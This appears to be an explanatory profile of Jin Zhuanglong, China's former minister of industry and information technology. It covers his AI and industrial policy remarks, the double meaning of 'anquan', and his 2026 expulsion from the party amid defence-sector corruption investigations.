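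Most of the other documents were about growth. In October 2023 MIIT and five partners set a target of more than 300 exaflops for China's total computing power by 2025. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The country had reached 230 exaflops by July 2024, according to Zhao Zhiguo, the ministry's chief engineer. MIIT's guideline on humanoid robots, published in November 2023, called for a preliminary "innovation system" by 2025 and a secure and reliable supply chain by 2027.

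In mid-2024, MIIT and three other bodies issued a plan for AI standards. It called for at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, and safety and governance was one of its seven areas. Also in 2024, MIIT invited companies to submit examples of AI in ten industries, from steel to electronics, as well as examples of evaluation datasets and safety-testing tools. The ministry was therefore doing some work on the safety of AI products, but this was a small part of a programme to spread their use.

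### What Jin meant by "safe"

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a remark about supply chains can be mistaken in translation for one about AI safety. Jin mostly used the word for supply chains. In the January 2024 interview he said he wanted to raise their "resilience and security", and he repeated the aim that August in Xinhua's *China to accelerate promotion of new industrialization, says minister* (2024). His essay gives the example of early 2020, when demand for masks and protective clothing jumped and China could raise production more than tenfold in a short time because it already had every kind of factory it needed.

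The word "controllable" is also ambiguous. In the essay, Jin repeated Xi's call for production chains that are "independently controllable, safe, and reliable". Xi has also called for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, in almost the same Chinese words. For supply chains, "controllable" means that foreign governments cannot cut them off, whereas for AI it means that people can direct and stop it. The March 2023 call for "independent and manageable" industrial chains probably expressed the supply-chain idea in a different translation.

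Jin used *anquan* in other senses too. In the January interview he cited the growth of China's cybersecurity industry, which had passed 200 billion yuan, and data security was on the agenda with Cook. In July 2024 he spoke of making factory equipment inherently safer, meaning designed so that accidents are less likely. He also warned in January about "disruptive changes" from new technology and the need to find "risk points". He was referring to the risk that a new technology would end China's lead in its world-leading industries, not to dangerous AI.

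A limited search found no statement by Jin about people losing control of AI, or about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much of what a minister says in meetings is never published, so he may have raised these subjects in private.

He had an obvious occasion to do so at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, which MIIT co-hosted and which was also a meeting on global AI governance. Jin launched a centre for AI in manufacturing there with Gerd Müller, the head of the UN's industrial development agency (UNIDO, 2024). It was the science minister, Yin Hejun, who told the conference that AI must always be "subject to human oversight", according to Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024).

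The day after the conference opened, a reporter in Beijing asked Jin about AI and humanoid robots. He replied that AI was profoundly changing how people worked and lived and had given the economy new momentum. He said that other countries were making plans for it and that Chinese companies should move early and keep investing.

Researchers close to the ministry did discuss AI risk. In July 2024 a party plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety. Hu Guodong, deputy party secretary of a research institute under MIIT, then argued in *构建人工智能安全治理体系刻不容缓* that the work was urgent, citing deepfake fraud and attacks that corrupt a model's training data. Slides from the same institute, *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究*, list loss of control as one of five ethical risks of AI. They date from April 2025, the month Jin lost the ministership, and survive in a copy on a financial website. Neither document records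 Jin's opinion of AI risk.

### Did he believe what he said?

A Chinese minister's speeches are weak evidence of his personal views, because officials show their loyalty by repeating the line the leadership sets. Jin's essay opens with a six-part summary of Xi's thinking on industry. In June 2024 he wrote in the party journal *Qiushi* about "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth driven by technology. *Accelerating the Development of New Quality Productive Forces* (Qiu, 2024) reports that he stressed the need to study and carry out Xi's guidance on the subject.

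Even Jin's livelier phrases were not unique to him. In November 2023 he said that traditional industries should not be abandoned as "low-end", and compared their renewal to an old tree putting out new shoots. His deputy, Xin, repeated both the warning and the comparison at the July 2024 press conference, and the South China Morning Post credited the warning to Jin. China Electronics News (2024) reported that at the legislature's session in March 2024, Jin summed up Chinese industry as "complete, varied, big and strong", the same four points that had outlined his January interview. Since the minister and his deputy used the same lines, the ministry's staff probably wrote many of them.

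Jin's frequent references to factories, suppliers and large engineering projects might reflect his nine years building an airliner, but MIIT's responsibilities would have led almost any minister to the same subjects. Yin, whose ministry dealt with research ethics, spoke about human oversight. Jin's silence on loss of control is therefore better evidence of what his job covered than of whether the danger worried him. A public disagreement with the official line, or an account from someone who had worked with him, would reveal more about his own views, but none has come to light.

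The policies continued after Jin lost his posts in 2025. That August the State Council published a national "AI+" plan, and by January 2026 MIIT and seven other departments had issued an action plan for AI in manufacturing, according to Huanqiu and GMT8 Press. In August 2026 Unitree became the first humanoid robot maker to list on a mainland Chinese stock exchange, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported.

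## Why was he removed and expelled, and what is known of the case?

The Communist Party expelled Jin for "serious violations of discipline and law", a standard phrase. No details of what he did are known, and the public record consists mostly of dates.

Jin met Tim Cook in Beijing on 23 October 2024 and dropped out of public view around the end of that year. He was still absent on 28 February 2025, when MIIT announced that Li Lecheng, until then governor of Liaoning province, had replaced him as party secretary. MIIT still called Jin "Comrade" in the notice, as the party does with members in good standing. He formally remained minister until 30 April, when the standing committee of the National People's Congress gave that post to Li as well.

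Retirement is an unlikely explanation. Jin was 60 when he lost the party post, ministers usually serve until about 65, and there was no word of a new job for him. But the party took another eighteen months to confirm publicly that he was in trouble.

### How the party expels a Central Committee member

Jin sat on the Central Committee, so his expulsion had to go through several bodies. Once the party leadership approves, the CCDI investigates senior civilian officials, normally together with the state's anti-corruption agency. The Politburo, about two dozen leaders who run the party between plenums, then decides on the punishment. Under the party's constitution, expelling a Central Committee member requires a two-thirds vote of the committee. The Politburo can act first if the committee is not in session, but the next plenum has to confirm the decision.

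The rule exists because the Central Committee elects the Politburo, and the smaller body should not be able to expel the people who elected it. In practice the vote looks like a formality, since the Politburo presides over the plenum.

The case of Sun Shaocheng, another Central Committee member, shows the usual sequence. The CCDI announced in January 2026 that he was under investigation. In September it published its findings, expelled him subject to the plenum's confirmation, and sent his case for judicial proceedings, according to Xinhua's *Former senior Chinese lawmaker expelled from CPC, public office* (2026). Military officers go through a parallel system. The Central Military Commission's disciplinary authority investigated Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general, and his case went to military prosecutors, but his expulsion also had to wait for a plenum, according to Xinhua's *Zhang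 Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

The plenum that dealt with all three men met in Beijing from 26 to 29 October 2026. Its theme was party discipline, and 162 full members and 117 alternates attended, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). The Chinese text lists the people punished. The committee approved CCDI reports on 18 people, including Jin, and military commission reports on another 16. It confirmed the Politburo's earlier decisions to expel 33 of the 34. The other, Li Yunze, lost his party posts but kept his membership. The communiqué gives no date for the Politburo's decision on Jin.

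### What the authorities have published

Sina Tech's report on the expulsion repeats the communiqué's wording and Jin's former titles, but does not specify an offence, a sum of money or a time period. The authorities published much more about some of the others. For Sun, Xinhua listed gifts and banquets, dishonesty during official inquiries, and large payments for help with project approvals and contracts. No comparable account of Jin's conduct has appeared.

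The phrase is a weak clue because, as Sun's case shows, it can cover anything from accepting a dinner to lying to the party, often in combination. Bribery is still a reasonable first guess, since AsiaOne's *China purges third Politburo member in deepening anti-graft drive* (2026), a news report on the fall of Ma Xingrui, calls the phrase the party's euphemism for corruption.

MIIT's party group backed the decision on 30 October, the day after the plenum. According to the ministry's account of the meeting, the group "resolutely supports" the expulsion and will draw lessons from Jin's case. It also promised to stay in line with the leadership around Xi in its political stance, direction, principles and path. A ministry would be expected to declare its loyalty after a former chief's fall, so the political language is not evidence that Jin's offence was political.

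Four weeks later the ministry held what it called a warning-education meeting. According to the ministry's report, Ye Min, who leads the CCDI's team inside the ministry, reviewed recent cases of misconduct, and officials watched a cautionary film. The ministry also warned them about "hunting", party slang for outsiders courting officials with favours. The report does not identify the cases, and Chinese government bodies routinely give such warnings, so this one should not be read as a description of Jin.

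Expulsion is a party decision that ends a person's membership, and only a court can convict him of a crime. By early December 2026 there was no report that the authorities had arrested or charged Jin or sent his case to prosecutors. The reference to violations of law makes a prosecution quite possible, and prosecutors may already have the case without having announced it. But expulsion does not always lead to a trial. When the party expelled Jin's predecessor, Xiao Yaqing, the state punished him with a demotion.

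Ma's case moved faster, at least in public. The investigation became public in April 2026 and the expulsion in July. A week after the plenum, Yicai reported that prosecutors in Yichang had charged him with taking bribes.

### Did the defence investigations bring him down?

Reports in 2025, including one in the South China Morning Post in March, linked Jin's removal to the corruption investigations then spreading through the defence sector. This is plausible because his posts at CASC, COSTIND and the military-civil fusion office had put him close to large contracts and the people who awarded them.

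Several officials with similar careers have since fallen, while others have not.

| Official | Post in the space or defence industry | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ma Xingrui | General manager of CASC | Expelled; charged with bribery |
| Lei Fanpei | Chairman of CASC | Expelled |
| Gu Jun | General manager of China National Nuclear Corporation | Expelled; case sent to prosecutors |
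| Zhang Jianhua | Deputy director of SASTIND | Accused of bribery by prosecutors |
| Yuan Jiajun | Commander of the Shenzhou programme | Not among those punished at the plenum |
| Zhang Qingwei | Minister in charge of COSTIND, then chairman of COMAC | Not among those punished at the plenum |
| Cheng Fubo | Chairman of AVIC | Promoted to head the state-assets regulator's party organisation |

Ma's case is the closest comparison. According to Yicai, the charge against him covers his years as deputy general manager and general manager of CASC, as well as his later posts in Guangdong and the Politburo. Prosecutors therefore allege that at least some of the bribery took place at the company where Jin was also a deputy general manager from 2001 to 2004. But the published charge doesn't include dates, the names of those who paid, or any mention of Jin.

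The investigations have also reached other officials. Global Times' *Three former senior officials expelled from CPC for serious violations* (2026) reported Gu's expulsion in July. AsiaOne reported that prosecutors had accused Zhang Jianhua in February, and that three lawmakers with ties to the defence, space and nuclear industries lost their seats the same month. Zhang Jianhua had worked under Ma at SASTIND, one of COSTIND's successors.

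The order of events weakens the argument, however. Jin lost his party post in February 2025. The authorities opened their investigation of Zhang Youxia in January 2026 and announced the one into Ma that April, so neither man's public downfall can have prompted Jin's. Investigators may have been secretly working on several related cases for much longer, or Jin's case may have led them to others, but there is no published evidence of either. The remaining evidence is that he disappeared during a campaign in an industry he had left for government by 2022, or in 2008 if one does not count his work on airliners and at the fusion office.

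Radio Free Asia's *五中全会公布处分大批军工领导* (2026) counted 16 people from the military side among the 34 cases, plus four leaders from the nuclear, space and other defence industries. It reported that some scholars think the industry figures probably had ties to General Zhang Youxia. This makes sense for executives who sold weapons, because Zhang once ran the department that bought them for the armed forces. The argument is much weaker for Jin, who was building airliners for most of that time.

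The CCDI, rather than the military, handled his case, but this also doesn't indicate whether the alleged misconduct involved weapons. Which body handles a case depends on whether the accused is a civilian or an officer. The CCDI also handled the cases of Lei and of Yuan Jie, who ran China's other big missile group.

The case may instead stem from Jin's time at MIIT, whose licences and industrial support gave companies reasons to seek his favour, or at COMAC, which spent heavily on suppliers while he was there. A defence connection is still the best guess, mainly because so many people from the same few organisations have fallen. But others from those organisations have survived, which is a reason for caution. Zhang Qingwei was Jin's superior at both COSTIND and COMAC, and if Jin's time at either had been the problem, one might expect investigators to have looked at Zhang too. Zhang's absence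 from the communiqué does not clear him, since the party announces such cases when it chooses.

### The 33 expulsions

The plenum expelled 24 full members, including Jin, and nine alternates, by Caixin's count. They made up about 9% of the 376 people elected to the committee in 2022. The plenum also promoted ten alternates to full membership. *На пленуме ЦК КПК из партии исключили 33 высокопоставленных чиновника* (2026), a summary of Western coverage in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, reports that absences reached a record and that NBC News called the expulsions the largest purge since Mao. Only 279 members and alternates attended. The 97 absent far outnumbered the 34 whose punishments were on the agenda, partly because of earlier expulsions.

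The party presents this as a fight against corruption. Zhang Fuhai, a deputy secretary of the CCDI, told reporters on 30 October that the leadership had "eliminated serious hidden dangers" in the party, the state and the military. He also said that the disciplinary authorities had punished 7.9 million people since 2012, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026). The same article reports that analysts see the purge as preparing the way for Xi to extend his rule at the party congress due in the second half of 2027.

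There is some evidence for both readings, and they are compatible. Almost every set of published findings includes bribery, and Ma now faces a specific criminal charge. A leader can also choose which corrupt officials to pursue and when, and the findings against Zhang Youxia went well beyond money. Xinhua reported that he and another general had formed "self-serving cliques" and been disloyal to the party.

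The consolidation reading needs some care because Xi had already been in charge for a decade when these people joined this Central Committee, and Jin became a minister that same year. If Xi is protecting his power, he is doing so partly against officials promoted under him. That would fit a worry about networks such as the one Ding and Tang described among the space engineers. But the party gave Cheng, another aerospace executive, one of the most important jobs in the state economy in the same year, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign against the group as a whole.

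Jin's case provides little evidence for either side. The list also includes people with no obvious defence connection, such as the diplomat Liu Jianchao and the former securities regulator Yi Huiman, so Jin's presence on it does not show why he was included. Without findings or a charge, outsiders cannot tell whether he took bribes, belonged to the wrong network, or both.

### The ministry after Jin

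Li Lecheng, an engineer who had run a machinery factory before entering politics, led MIIT for about a year and a half. Sina Tech reported that he was still party secretary and minister on 18 September 2026, when he spoke at a meeting of the ministry's senior officials. Five days later the party appointed him party secretary of Anhui province. The legislature's standing committee formally ended his term as minister on 6 November, in a decision published by Xinhua.

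Li left in a normal transfer to an important provincial post, which the party announced, whereas it had named no new post for Jin when he left.

By early December there was no sign of a new minister or party secretary. Ke Jixin, a vice-minister, has been the most visible leader since Li left. He relayed the plenum's decisions to the ministry on 30 October and chaired the warning-education meeting on 27 November, but the ministry still described him only as a vice-minister and member of the party group. In September's list of the ministry's leaders, Xin Guobin and two others came between Li and Ke, so Ke may just be filling in until the party appoints someone.
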